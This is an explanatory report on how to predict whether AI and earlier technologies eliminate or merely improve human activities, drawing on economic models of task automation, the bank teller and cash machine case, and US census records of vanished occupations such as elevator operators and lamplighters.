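# Predicting which human activities AI will eliminate rather than improve

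## What it means for an activity to disappear

Some technologies make an activity faster or better while people carry on doing it, as the power drill did for carpentry. Others leave almost nobody doing the activity, as happened with lighting gas street lamps by hand. Translators, programmers and many others now have a strong interest in knowing in advance which of these to expect from generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or computer code on request.

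It is difficult to know beforehand whether a machine will eliminate an activity or improve it, because both can start with a great saving of labour. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) notes that machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose because cheap cloth sold in such quantities. With each yard taking a fiftieth of the labour, output must have grown more than fiftyfold if weavers worked similar hours. Lamplighting, by contrast, was disappearing by 1929. *Lamplighters Gone*, an Auckland newspaper article from that year held by Papers Past, reports that one mechanic in a New York substation could light as many as 2,000 electric lamps with a single switch, and that the city's last lamplighters were looking for other work. The labour saving was enormous in both cases, so nobody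 could have predicted from its size alone which trade would last.

### Activities, tasks and occupations

Here, an activity is something people spend time doing for a purpose, paid or unpaid, such as washing clothes or connecting telephone calls. A task is one unit of work within a job. David Autor's *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (2013) distinguishes tasks from skills, which are a worker's capabilities for doing tasks. The distinction matters because a machine can suddenly take over a task while the worker still has the skill, at least for a time.

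The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2010 SOC User Guide* defines a job as the set of tasks one worker performs (economists call this set a task bundle) and an occupation as a category of jobs with similar work and skills. Occupations are therefore broad. The 2018 US classification sorts millions of jobs into 867 detailed occupations, according to the Bureau's *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*.

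The bureau's own example of a job is turnpike toll collector, which falls under the broad occupation of cashiers. If every toll collector in the country lost that job, the occupation tables would show at most a slight dip in cashiers, because most cashiers work in shops.

### What can happen to an activity

Bessen uses the word automation only for cases where a machine takes over all or part of a task and so reduces the labour the task needs. He treats separately the cases where a product goes out of use or the work moves to someone else. This distinction is helpful because people tend to blame automation whenever technology played a part in ending a job.

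His definition of automation still covers two situations, which this report names separately. Augmentation means that people keep doing the activity, with a tool that makes them faster or better at it. Automation, in the narrower sense used from here on, means that the task still gets done, but by a machine instead of a person. One machine can do both. The power loom automated throwing the shuttle, which augmented the weaver, who could now mind several looms.

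Toll collection is close to a pure case of automation. In 2020 the Pennsylvania Turnpike Commission announced that it would lay off about 500 people, mostly toll collectors, and would never go back to taking cash, as the AASHTO Journal reported in *Pennsylvania Turnpike Lays Off 500 as it Goes All-Electronic*. Drivers still pay tolls, either through a transponder in the car or by a bill that the commission mails after reading the number plate. A forecaster could have foreseen the end of the toll booth for years and still missed the date, because the pandemic affected the timing. The commission stopped taking cash in March 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19, and made the change permanent after toll revenue had dropped by more than $100 million.

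Obsolescence means that nobody does the task any more, human or machine, because a new product or process has removed the need for it. Western Union, the American company, handled 200 million telegrams in 1929 and about 20,000 in 2005, according to CBS News in *End Of The Line For The Telegram*. It ended the service on 27 January 2006, and no machine sends telegrams in its place. The company's archivist told VOA, for *The Western Union Telegram Is No More*, that telephones, faxes and email had made the telegram obsolete. Automation, by contrast, can increase the use of a task. Autor points out that when computers took over routine tasks such as calculation, the cost of those tasks fell by orders of magnitude and businesses used vastly more of them. People with a talent for calculating by hand gained little or nothing from that growth.

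In a transfer, the task moves to other people, often unpaid customers. Bessen's example is the airline check-in kiosk, which shifted work from ticket agents to travellers. He says this is not automation, since the labour per passenger need not fall and might even rise with self-service. Autor, by contrast, says the check-in machine substitutes for agents in assigning seats and dispensing boarding passes, while helping them with other work, such as finding a stranded passenger another flight. I think each description fits a different part of the job, because the machine prints the pass and the traveller does the typing that the agent used to do. Work also moves between paid occupations. In the 1980s, desktop publishing software let graphic designers compose pages themselves instead of sending drafts back and forth to typesetters, and employment shifted from typesetting to design.

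Some activities outlive their economic use. Cars replaced horses for transport, but people still ride for sport and pleasure. The public historian Lucy Davis (2024) records that amateur radio operators kept wireless telegraphy going into this century. Other activities shrink to a tiny trade. Victorian London had more than 25,000 lamplighters, according to the London Museum. Five now look after the remaining gas lamps, which number about 1,300 according to the museum and 1,100 according to *Lighting up London for 200 years*, by Centrica, the owner of British Gas. These five are still called lamplighters, but clock timers turn the lamps on and off.

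An activity can disappear for reasons other than technology. Bessen followed the occupations in the 1950 US census forward to 2010 and found that some, such as boardinghouse keeper, dwindled because customers stopped wanting the service. He attributed only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation.

### A working definition of elimination

This report counts an activity as eliminated when the human time spent on it per capita has fallen at least 90% from its peak. Requiring a fall to zero would be useless, because hobbyists and tiny trades keep old activities going. This working definition is the report's own, and 90% is a round number. A threshold of 85% or 95% would move some borderline cases without changing the idea.

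The definition uses time rather than jobs so that unpaid work counts. A transfer therefore usually falls short of elimination, because the total includes the minutes travellers spend at the kiosk as well as the agents' minutes. The definition uses time per head because populations grow. If a population doubles, total hours need to fall by only 80% for hours per head to fall by 90%.

An activity's peak can be hard to pin down. The news reports on Western Union's last telegram treat 1929 as the high point, whereas the Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Western Union* puts the peak of American telegraph use in the 1940s. The disagreement doesn't matter here, because a fall from 200 million messages to 20,000 is already 99.99%, and a higher peak would make it larger. For an activity that had dropped by about 88%, the choice of peak year could decide whether it counts as having disappeared.

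An activity can be both augmented and eliminated, because augmentation describes what a tool does for the people who still do the activity, while elimination depends on how much of the activity remains. Time per head equals output per head multiplied by the hours each unit of output takes. If a tool makes everyone ten times faster and people want no more of the product than before, time per head falls by 90%. The activity then counts as eliminated, even though everyone still doing it has a better tool.

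The same calculation applies to weaving. Labour per yard fell to 2% of its old level, so cloth per head had to rise more than fivefold to keep weaving above the 10% line. Bessen found that jobs rose, which makes this likely but doesn't quite prove it, because the population was also growing and a count of jobs leaves out the cloth that families once wove for themselves.

### How narrowly to describe an activity

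Whether an activity has disappeared depends heavily on how one describes it, as street lighting shows. New York once had more than 500 gas lamplighters, who had their own union. Only two were left in 1929, and later there were none. If one describes the activity as "lighting gas lamps by hand," it has plainly been eliminated.

The answer is nearly as clear if we describe the activity as "switching street lamps on and off." The Papers Past article mentions young men who still walked a round on the Lower East Side to switch on electric lamps that the central system had yet to reach, and 500 lamps in Central Park that ran on clocks wound once a week. Mechanics in ten substations switched the rest with a few hand movements, alongside their other duties. The article doesn't give the hours worked, but a drop of less than 90% seems very unlikely.

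If the activity is described as "lighting the streets", it had not disappeared from New York by 1928. The city had 115,592 street lamps that year and spent just under $5 million on their upkeep and current. An engineer and his staff drew up a table of lighting times for every day of the year, and emergency crews mended broken wires. The people responsible for lighting the streets had changed several times since an early city ordinance required householders to do it, with a lantern and candle on a pole at every seventh house.

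Whether an activity has disappeared depends on how it is described. Under a narrow enough description, nearly everything people did a century ago has ended, while under a broad enough one, such as "communicating" or "getting from place to place", nothing ever ends. Two people could make opposite predictions about translation, agree on every fact ten years later, and each claim to have been right, because one meant typing out a first draft and the other meant the whole process of getting a contract into German. The only solution I can see is to fix the description before looking at the outcome, preferably by borrowing it from a list that somebody else drew up for another purpose, such as a census classification. But borrowed categories can also hide what happens to a particular activity, as when toll collectors are counted among cashiers.

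How broadly a forecaster describes an activity determines whether a prediction that it will disappear counts as correct. Workers have a more personal stake. Page composition continued after designers took it over, but typesetters lost that work. A toll collector cares whether people are still employed to collect tolls and whether other cashiering jobs are open, but cares little whether roads still charge tolls.

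People who check a machine's output need to know above all whether the task is still being done. If it has become obsolete, as sending telegrams has, there is nothing left to check, but if it has been automated, the output continues while fewer and fewer people have any practice in producing it. Sometimes this is no problem. The New York engineers built their system so that a severed control wire turned on the nearby lamps, sometimes more than a hundred of them. Any passer-by who saw them burning at noon could tell the company, and needed no skill in lighting lamps to notice the fault. But spotting a wrong clause in a translated contract takes someone who reads both languages well, and people mostly acquire that skill by translating or doing something much like it.

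### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory offers an explanation of why weavers multiplied and lamplighters did not. The explanation depends largely on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Economists can use the theory to work out the effects of a given elasticity, but it is much less useful for predicting what machines will be able to do or how much of a cheaper service people will want.

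Census and job records cover whole countries over many decades, so they are the natural source for a base rate of how often occupations disappear in general. But they have two large gaps. The US classification covers only work for pay or profit, and it may not list an occupation separately if its workers are too few and too scattered for the surveys to pick up. The records also show little of what people do all day. In German surveys that Autor cites, which asked workers about their activities, most of the change in tasks between 1979 and 1999 took place within detailed occupations, where a headcount would miss it.

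Time-use diaries, in which people write down what they did during a day, include unpaid work and hobbies, and they measure exactly what the working definition requires. They suit laundry better than airline check-in, since a couple of minutes at a kiosk will probably be recorded as travel. A close study of one trade, such as telephone operating, can show the order of events and what happened to the workers, but not how typical the trade was.

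Old forecasts show how well people have done at this kind of prediction, but the ones people remember may not be a fair sample. Applying a fixed rule to historical data avoids that problem, but whoever designs the rule already knows how things turned out.

For generative AI, forecasters often rely on exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Because the scores count both, a high score doesn't show whether AI will eliminate an activity or improve it. Studies of actual work since these tools spread don't depend on such estimates, but they cover only a few years, and an activity can take longer than that to disappear, as when New York took about a dozen years to get rid of 40,000 gas lamps.

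Research on skill decay and on oversight deals with what happens after an activity disappears. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Oversight means having a system's work checked by people who can notice errors and correct or stop the system. Researchers can measure how quickly an ability fades in people who once had it, but it is much harder to run an experiment on a generation that never learned it.

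## Economic theory of when work is eliminated

A machine that takes over part of a job affects employment in two opposite ways. Each unit of the product needs fewer hours of work, which cuts jobs. The product also becomes cheaper to make, and if competition lowers its price, people buy more of it, which adds jobs. In the simplest economic account, the activity shrinks if the first effect is larger and grows if the second is.

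### Partial automation

Suppose a machine removes a share *a* of the labour that each unit needs, so that 1 − *a* remains. Suppose also that the price falls in the same proportion, and that the demand elasticity *e* is the same at every price. Buyers then take (1 − a)^(−e) times as much as before. Employment equals the quantity sold times the labour in each unit, so its new level, as a fraction of the old one, is

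(1 − a) × (1 − a)^(−e) = (1 − a)^(1 − e)

Take a machine that halves the labour, so that *a* is 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment becomes 0.5^0.5, or 0.71 of its old level, a fall of 29%. With an elasticity of 1.5 it becomes 0.5^(−0.5), or 1.41, a rise of 41%. At an elasticity of exactly 1 the two effects cancel. Larger savings of labour widen the gap between the outcomes:

| Labour removed per unit | Employment if e = 0.5 | Employment if e = 1 | Employment if e = 1.5 |
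|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% of old level | 100% | 141% |
| 90% | 32% | 100% | 316% |
| 98% | 14% | 100% | 707% |

Employment falls by at most *a*, the share of labour the machine removes, and it falls that far only if buyers don't respond to the lower price. A machine that removes less than 90% of the labour therefore cannot by itself push an activity below the 10% threshold that defines elimination here, provided population and demand for the product otherwise hold steady. Removing 98% of the labour does so only if the elasticity of demand is below about 0.41.

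In the best-known real case, nineteenth-century weaving, machines removed 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth and the number of weavers rose, which Bessen attributes to highly elastic demand. If only the price had changed, the formula would require an elasticity above 1. But population and incomes were also growing, so the rise in the number of weavers is weaker evidence of elastic demand than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that population growth alone had increased cloth sales fivefold. To keep the number of weavers steady, cheaper cloth would then have had to multiply sales only tenfold instead of fiftyfold, which requires an elasticity of about 0.6. The number of weavers would have stayed the same while weaving time per head of population fell by 80%.

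The assumption that the price falls in proportion to the labour is also optimistic. If wages make up 60% of the cost and nothing else gets cheaper, halving the labour cuts the price by only 30%. An elasticity of 1.5 then gives a 15% fall in employment instead of a 41% rise, and the elasticity has to be nearly 2 for employment to hold steady.

Workers can also lose out to another occupation that has better tools, as typesetters did to graphic designers. Bessen looked for both effects in US occupations from 1980 to 2013. Employment grew about 1.7% a year faster in occupations with average computer use than in those with none, but it grew more slowly in occupations where other workers in the same industry used computers more. The net gain was about 0.45% a year. These are associations, and employers may have bought computers for work that was growing anyway.

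### Complete automation

The formula breaks down when a machine does everything. With an elasticity of 1.5, removing 99% of the labour multiplies employment by ten, and removing 99.99% multiplies it by a hundred. At 100% the formula divides by zero, but actual employment is zero, because selling more units creates no work if making them takes no human labour. Bessen similarly distinguishes complete automation of an occupation, which means a net loss of jobs in it, from partial automation, which need not.

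The sudden jump from a hundredfold increase to nothing comes from assuming that the product becomes free once no labour is needed to make it. Real products also need machines and materials. If these make up 2% of the original price and never get cheaper, and the elasticity stays at 1.5, employment is 37% above its old level when machines have removed half the labour, and about two and a half times its old level when they have removed 90%. It then falls to 1.9 times its old level at 99%, and to a third of that level at 99.9%.

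So an occupation could grow for decades under automation and then collapse, even if buyers' response to prices never changed. A forecaster who measured the elasticity correctly during the growth years would still miss the collapse. Predicting it requires knowing whether people will keep doing some part of the work, which the formula can't show because it treats labour as a single uniform quantity.

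### Tasks that multiply each other

Several economists have modeled a job as a set of separate tasks that depend on one another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) assumes that the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly reduces the value of all the others. The economist Michael Kremer introduced this kind of production model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's version, a worker has a fixed amount of time, and when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others.

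Suppose a worker has eight hours and two tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. Splitting the day evenly gives an output of 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine does one task at a quality of 3, the worker can spend all eight hours on the other, and output rises to 3 × 8 = 24. The firm gains even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. Automating the second task is much harder because the worker now spends the whole day on it. Leaving wages aside, the machine's quality there would have to exceed 8.

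Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, and that firms may have to automate several at once even when machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the machines increase the value of the work people still do. They add that exposure scores, which add up the risk task by task, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. In the toy case, the job survives and becomes more productive, but the worker no longer does the first of the two tasks, a change that job records would not show.

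### Chains of steps

The order of the tasks also matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps in which a person or an AI must complete every step. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. Suppose the data scientist asks an AI system to find the data, run the analysis and draft the report. The person still defines the question, checks the report and presents the findings, but nobody checks the data or the analysis separately, because the AI uses its output from each step in the next. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps an AI chain, and count a step as automated only if no person reviews its output.

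To see when a firm would chain AI steps together, suppose that prompting the AI for one step and checking the result takes a person time *t*, and that the AI succeeds with probability *q*. Repeating the step until it works takes *t*/*q* on average. In a chain, the person checks only the last step, so the expected time is that step's *t* divided by the product of all the steps' success probabilities. A longer chain fails more often, but each attempt takes no longer to check.

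Demirer and colleagues work through three neighbouring steps:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to prompt and check the AI once | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm considers each step alone, a person should do the first step, which takes 25 by hand and about 26 (25/0.95) with AI, and the middle step, which takes 6 by hand and nearly 12 with AI. The AI should do the last step, and the total is 35.4. If the AI instead does all three steps and a person checks only the end result, an attempt succeeds about one time in four and the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The AI then does the middle step even though it gets that step wrong seven times out of ten and a person would do it in about half the time. The firm gains by avoiding the long first step. If a person did the middle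 step, somebody would have to check the first step's output before using it, and that check alone takes 25.

All of this depends on how well the last check works. The model assumes that this check catches every failed attempt and takes the same time however long the chain is. Demirer and colleagues note that the mechanism would still hold if each added step made checking take slightly longer. An error in the data that can't be seen in a fluent report is a bigger problem. In the numerical example, though, if a person also reviews the output of the middle step without doing that step, the total rises only from 15.6 to 16.7.

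Prediction is also difficult because the order of a job's steps can decide whether a firm uses AI at all. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two that suit AI and two that don't. The cheapest plan uses no AI when the two kinds alternate, but uses it for both suitable steps when those are next to each other.

Gradual progress in AI also shifts work to machines in jumps. In a two-step version of the example, with AI quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the firm uses no AI below 0.5, hands over the easy step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and chains both steps above that. Between 0.5 and 0.92, better AI makes the work cheaper but moves no further step to the machine, so someone watching the hard step through years of improvement would see no sign that AI was about to take it over.

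Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in O\*NET, the US government's database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations, and in a catalogue of 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had listed in sequence. O\*NET doesn't give the order of its tasks, so they had a language model order them. To identify which tasks people already give to AI, they used records of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, sorted by O\*NET task, and matched the business steps to the most similar O\*NET tasks.

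Consecutive steps done by AI formed runs averaging 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings, but most runs were evidently a single step. A task in O\*NET was about 11 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the task next to it was, and 4 to 6 points more likely when the researchers compared similar occupations or similar kinds of work.

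The evidence that scattering AI-suitable steps lowers AI use in a job is mixed. The abstract of an earlier version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* listed this prediction as supported. In the October 2026 version, the effect is clear in the business processes, but the estimates for 872 occupations are too close to zero to tell from no effect. Demirer and colleagues think this is because the order of steps is recorded for the business processes but guessed for the occupations. That may be right, but the business process data also have a weakness. Neighbouring steps often have similar wording, so the matching could have given them the same label whether or not anybody does them together.

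The researchers present all these results as associations. The conversation records also can't show whether a person checked the intermediate steps, and the analysis treats checked and unchecked AI work alike. The data are therefore consistent with AI use spreading to neighbouring steps, but so far only the model supports the more striking claim that people give up steps they would do better than AI.

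### How tightly a job holds together

Even when a machine can do a task, a firm may be unable to remove that task from a worker's job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) start from the premise that employers pay for jobs and rarely buy single tasks. In their two-task model, presented in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, the effect of AI depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks. As they explain in a Silicon Continent newsletter post, *The task is not the job*, the bundle is weak if separation is cheap. AI then takes over part of the work, the human role narrows and labour's share falls. If separation is expensive, the bundle is strong and people keep the job, using AI as a tool.

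Demirer and colleagues use an example to show why people keep tasks they could hand over. Professors wipe their own boards, at professors' pay, although almost anyone could do it. Finding a lower-paid person and explaining what to wipe while the lecture waited would take more time than it saved. In their model, AI reduces the skill a broad job needs, which favours keeping tasks together, but it also makes handing work over easier, for instance by writing the summary for the next person, which favours splitting them. They don't predict which effect will be larger.

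According to a talk summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, a bundle of tasks can hold together because the tasks must be coordinated, because knowledge from one helps with another, or because an employer can measure their results only jointly. Its example is radiology. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, yet the specialty is among the best paid and is hiring at record levels. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases.

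The example is weak evidence for the theory because everybody now knows radiologists kept their jobs, and it's easy to find reasons why a surviving job was a strong bundle. The theory will help forecasters only if they can measure the cost of separating a job's tasks before they know the outcome. For instance, they could record how often firms already split the tasks between different people. But a job's present boundaries are only partial evidence of that cost, since typesetting and page design were separate trades before software merged them.

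A strong task bundle may also protect one worker at another's expense. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes how a top job can survive because its tasks stay together, while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. For example, a lawyer who once had an assistant to search old cases might now do the searching with software, so that the lawyer's job looks augmented while the assistant's is eliminated.

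### Cash machines and bank tellers

Economists' favourite example of harmless automation has been the bank teller. In his March 2026 blog essay *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, David Oks uses the same example to argue that it is "paradigm replacement, not task automation, that actually displaces workers" (Oks, 2026). By a paradigm he means a whole way of organising an activity, such as banking in branches. Fortune (2026) called the essay influential.

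A branch of Chemical Bank on Long Island installed the first American cash machine in 1969, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2015). The machines spread slowly until Citibank invested $50 million in them in 1977. According to Oks, a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller. The number of machines per million Americans rose from 31 in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000. The average branch went from 21 tellers to about 13.

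Yet the total number of tellers did not collapse, and the usual explanation is that cheaper branches led banks to open more of them. Oks quotes figures from David Autor showing that from 1988 to 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. If each branch needs a third fewer tellers, the number of branches has to grow by half to keep the total steady. On these figures, new branches saved most, but not all, of the urban teller jobs that the machines would otherwise have removed.

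Most of the growth in bank teller jobs that people credit to cash machines seems to have happened before the machines were widespread. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. But Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. If both are right, most of the doubling took place in the 1970s, when few customers had access to a cash machine.

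Deregulation is a rival explanation for the new branches. American law had long restricted where banks could open them, and Autor says that deregulation encouraged the expansion. Bessen likewise attributes part of an earlier surge in bank employment to deregulation. Some branches would have opened without the cash machine, so the case is poor evidence of how strongly banks responded to lower costs. Comparing states that relaxed their rules at different times would help separate the two causes.

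Then the number fell. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has published two kinds of count, and they differ in ways that affect the argument:

| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 608,000 | 308,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 |
| 2016 | 502,700 | 235,000 |
| 2023 | 340,820 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 |

The totals for 2006, 2010 and 2025 come from successive editions of the bureau's occupational handbook: *Tellers* with projections to 2016, *Tellers* of 2012, and the current Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*. The figures for 2016 and 2023 are from other bureau publications. The full-time numbers are from FRED's *Employed full time*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis republishes from the bureau's household survey. Since the columns come from different surveys, the gap between them isn't the number of part-time tellers.

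Oks correctly quotes the full-time series, which shows a steeper early decline. Between 2010 and 2016 full-time tellers fell by 29% and all tellers by 10%. By 2025 the declines had reached 45% and 39%. Correcting a remark by Vice President J. D. Vance, Oks also writes that the country has far fewer tellers now than when the cash machine was created. He is right relative to population, but appears to be wrong in absolute numbers, since 339,200 is more than the Ford School's figure for 1970.

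Oks's explanation is mobile banking. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and within a few years customers could deposit cheques and see their balances by phone. The share of customers who mainly used branches fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025, according to Schickling. Commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and have since fallen by nearly 30%, Oks reports, and Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

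Branch closures can account for only part of the loss of teller jobs. The US population grew by about 11% after 2009, so a 30% fall in branches per head means roughly 22% fewer branches. The number of tellers fell by 39%, which implies that the remaining branches employ about a fifth fewer tellers on average. Fewer visits would explain some of that, as would more capable cash machines, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to take over tasks such as issuing debit cards.

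The timing raises other doubts. The bureau's count of all tellers dropped by 48,000 between 2006 and 2010, when banking apps were new and a financial crisis was under way, though the full-time series rose over the same years. Customers could also avoid the branch by using a computer, and online banking was already common by 2005, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay. The pandemic then eliminated many teller jobs quickly. In the FRED series, the number of full-time tellers fell by 91,000 in the nine years to 2019 and by another 77,000 in the next three. The number had recovered by only 19,000 by 2025, which suggests that the pandemic mostly hastened a lasting change in customers' habits. But these figures can't show how many tellers there would be without the pandemic.

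Changes in the law also contributed. Schickling points to the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, which gave electronic signatures the same standing as ink and so helped customers open accounts and borrow without visiting a branch. The Check 21 Act of 2003 let banks replace paper cheques with copies made from images, which made it practical to deposit a cheque by photographing it. Both laws came years before the steep decline, so they can't explain its timing on their own, but the phone probably couldn't have had its effect without them.

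The bureau's own forecasts show how hard the decline was to predict. The edition of *Tellers* with 2006 figures projected 13% growth, to 689,000 tellers by 2016, because banks were opening branches in supermarkets and shopping malls. The actual number in 2016 was 27% below that projection. The same entry warned that electronic banking would reduce the need for tellers in the long run, so the bureau had identified the cause of the decline but expected the growth in branches to outweigh it.

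### Replacing a way of working

The bank case supports a narrower version of Oks's claim than the one he draws from it. While cash machines spread, the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, but banks opened more branches and total teller employment held up. Since 2010 the number per branch has fallen by only about a fifth, on the rough estimate above, yet total employment has dropped by 39%. Jobs were lost in the period when branches were saving less labour because demand for branches, which had grown in the earlier period, was shrinking.

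The employment formula assumes that people want the product as much as before and respond only to its price. When a substitute draws customers away, only a share *s* of the old demand remains at any given price, and employment becomes *s* × (1 − a)^(1 − e). If *s* falls below 0.1, the activity can disappear without a machine doing any of its tasks. This happened to the telegram, and a forecaster who asked only whether a machine could deliver telegrams would have missed it.

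Models of tasks within a job have the same limitation. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they hold the set of steps fixed, so their model leaves out steps that appear or disappear. *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, is closer to Oks. It formally models organisations whose decisions affect each other. AI makes individual decisions more variable, which causes problems for everyone who depends on them, and in some important cases firms do better to adopt it as part of a redesigned system than task by task. That supports Oks's view that the large gains come only with reorganisation, but it doesn't show that reorganisation eliminates more jobs.

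Other cases count against a general rule. A machine replaced elevator operators, doing the same task in the same buildings for the same passengers. Schickling, who broadly agrees with Oks, makes an exception for occupations with a very narrow set of activities, such as switchboard operators, though AT&T was slow to adopt the automatic switching that replaced them. Both exceptions fit the earlier models, because when a job consists almost entirely of the automated task, the automation is close to complete and the worker has no other tasks to move to.

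Replacing a way of working doesn't always remove jobs. Online shopping replaced the trip to the shop for many purchases, yet the United States still has 15 to 16 million retail workers, about as many as in the 1990s, according to Fortune. That is a mild decline relative to population.

Oks could answer that online shopping only partly replaced the old way, or that the push-button elevator was itself a new paradigm. But "paradigm" is so flexible that any technology that destroys jobs can qualify afterwards, unless somebody decides beforehand what counts as a new way of working. The idea would be more testable if forecasters asked whether customers can now get what they wanted without the place or product that the workers served. For bank branches, a forecaster could have tracked this each year in surveys of how people did their banking.

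Applying his argument to AI, Oks expects little displacement while firms fit AI into jobs designed for people, and much more once they build organisations around it. Peyman Shahidi, one of Demirer's co-authors, similarly told MIT Sloan that managers should redesign workflows to suit AI rather than add AI to existing ones. Neither offers a way to tell when firms will make this change.

Bank tellers are far from eliminated, even though a whole way of working has been replaced. There were 44% fewer in 2025 than in 2006, or about half as many relative to population. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 294,500 in 2035, still nearly half the 2006 number. Some of the work has moved to customers, who now photograph their own cheques, and teller headcounts don't include the time customers spend on this.

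## Vanished occupations and tasks in census and job records

Economists can work out what would make an activity disappear, but they need records to learn how often it happens. Governments have counted workers by occupation for more than a century, so one method is to check which occupations on an old list still exist. By that test, automation almost never eliminates an occupation. Job titles and individual tasks appear and disappear far more often, and counting occupations misses most of that change.

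### One occupation out of 271

Bessen applied this method to 271 detailed occupations when he compared the 1950 census with that of 2010. Because census classifications change over time, he used IPUMS, a research database that matches occupational categories across censuses. Classifiers merge occupations that become too small into larger ones, and sometimes they only change an occupation's name. Bessen therefore examined every 1950 occupation that later classifications had renamed or merged.

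James Bessen compared the occupations listed in the 1950 US census with those that remained in 2010. Many had disappeared, including telegraph operators, whose work had become obsolete, but he attributes only the loss of elevator operators mainly to automation. Machines took over a great deal of work in those sixty years, but almost always only part of any one job.

According to press accounts of the finding, 32 occupations disappeared because demand fell and 5 because technology made them obsolete. Neither number appears in the passage where Bessen reports the comparison, in the May 2016 version of his paper or the October one. If these numbers are right, 38 of the 271 occupations (14%) disappeared in sixty years, and automation was the main cause for one of them.

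The business news site Quartz reported that automation had eliminated one of 271 occupations over sixty years, and expected the pattern to continue. This count is a poor base rate for forecasting. It makes elimination by automation look rare enough to almost ignore, but an occupation could lose nearly all its workers and still be counted as surviving.

### Nearly empty categories

Bessen examined only the occupations that later classifications had renamed or merged, so an occupation that kept its own line in the tables counted as surviving, however few people still did the work. The U.S. Census Bureau's historical tables for 1900 to 1970 still list several occupations separately even though they had almost disappeared. The last column below shows the fall in each occupation's share of all workers, a reasonable stand-in for time spent on the work per person in the population.

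| Occupation | Largest count | 1950 | 1970 | Fall in share of workforce, largest count to 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding and lodging housekeepers | 165,000 (1910) | 30,000 | 7,000 | 98% |
| Blacksmiths, forgemen and hammermen | 238,000 (1910) | 60,000 | 26,000 | 95% |
| Telegraph operators | 75,000 (1920) | 36,000 | 13,000 | 91% |
| Elevator operators | 97,000 (1950) | 97,000 | 37,000 | 72% |

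By 1970 the first three occupations had passed the 90% threshold that defines elimination here, but all three were still listed as categories that year. Elevator operators, Bessen's one example of automation, had declined the least of the four.

Because Bessen's comparison starts in 1950, it also misses earlier declines. Boardinghouse keepers had already lost about 88% of their 1910 share by then, and trades that died out completely before 1950 are not on his list.

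Blacksmiths also show how hard it is to assign a single cause to each occupation's decline. They lost work to obsolescence, because cars left fewer horses to shoe, and to automation, because factories used machines to make the tools and fittings that smiths had forged by hand. The census doesn't record why the number of workers in an occupation changes, so sorting occupations by cause takes judgement. Bessen gives no rule for doing this in the paragraph and footnote that describe his comparison. Another researcher might well have found two or three cases of automation instead of one, but probably not as many as thirty.

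### Elevator operators and typists

Elevators that passengers could operate themselves existed by about 1900. The census counted 13,000 elevator operators in 1900, and the number rose at every census through 1950, reaching 25,000 in 1910, 68,000 in 1930 and 97,000 in 1950. It then fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970, when about one worker in 2,200 operated an elevator, almost exactly the same proportion as in 1900.

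Automatic elevators existed in 1900. A prediction then that they would eliminate the operator's job would have been right, but it would have seemed wrong for fifty years. The only early sign in the figures that the job would disappear is that operators' share of the workforce stopped rising after 1940. The counts can't show why building owners kept hiring operators for so long. Cities were putting up more buildings tall enough to need elevators, which could explain the growth in operators even if some owners had already switched to automatic elevators.

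Census records also leave out elevator passengers, who now do part of the operator's work unpaid, but the omission hardly matters here. If an operator carried 500 passengers in an eight-hour shift, and each passenger now spends two seconds pressing a button, the total would be about 17 minutes, or 3.5% of the operator's time. Operating elevators would therefore still count as eliminated.

Counts of typists omit the typing done by people in other jobs. The Census Bureau's tables combine typists with stenographers and secretaries, a group that grew from 134,000 people in 1900 to 1.66 million in 1950 and 3.9 million in 1970, when it included nearly one worker in twenty. The group's share of employment then fell as word processors and later personal computers spread, and typist became a rare job title, but nearly everyone who works at a desk began to type. A prediction in 1970 that computers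 would end typing would have been completely wrong, even though they largely ended the typist's job.

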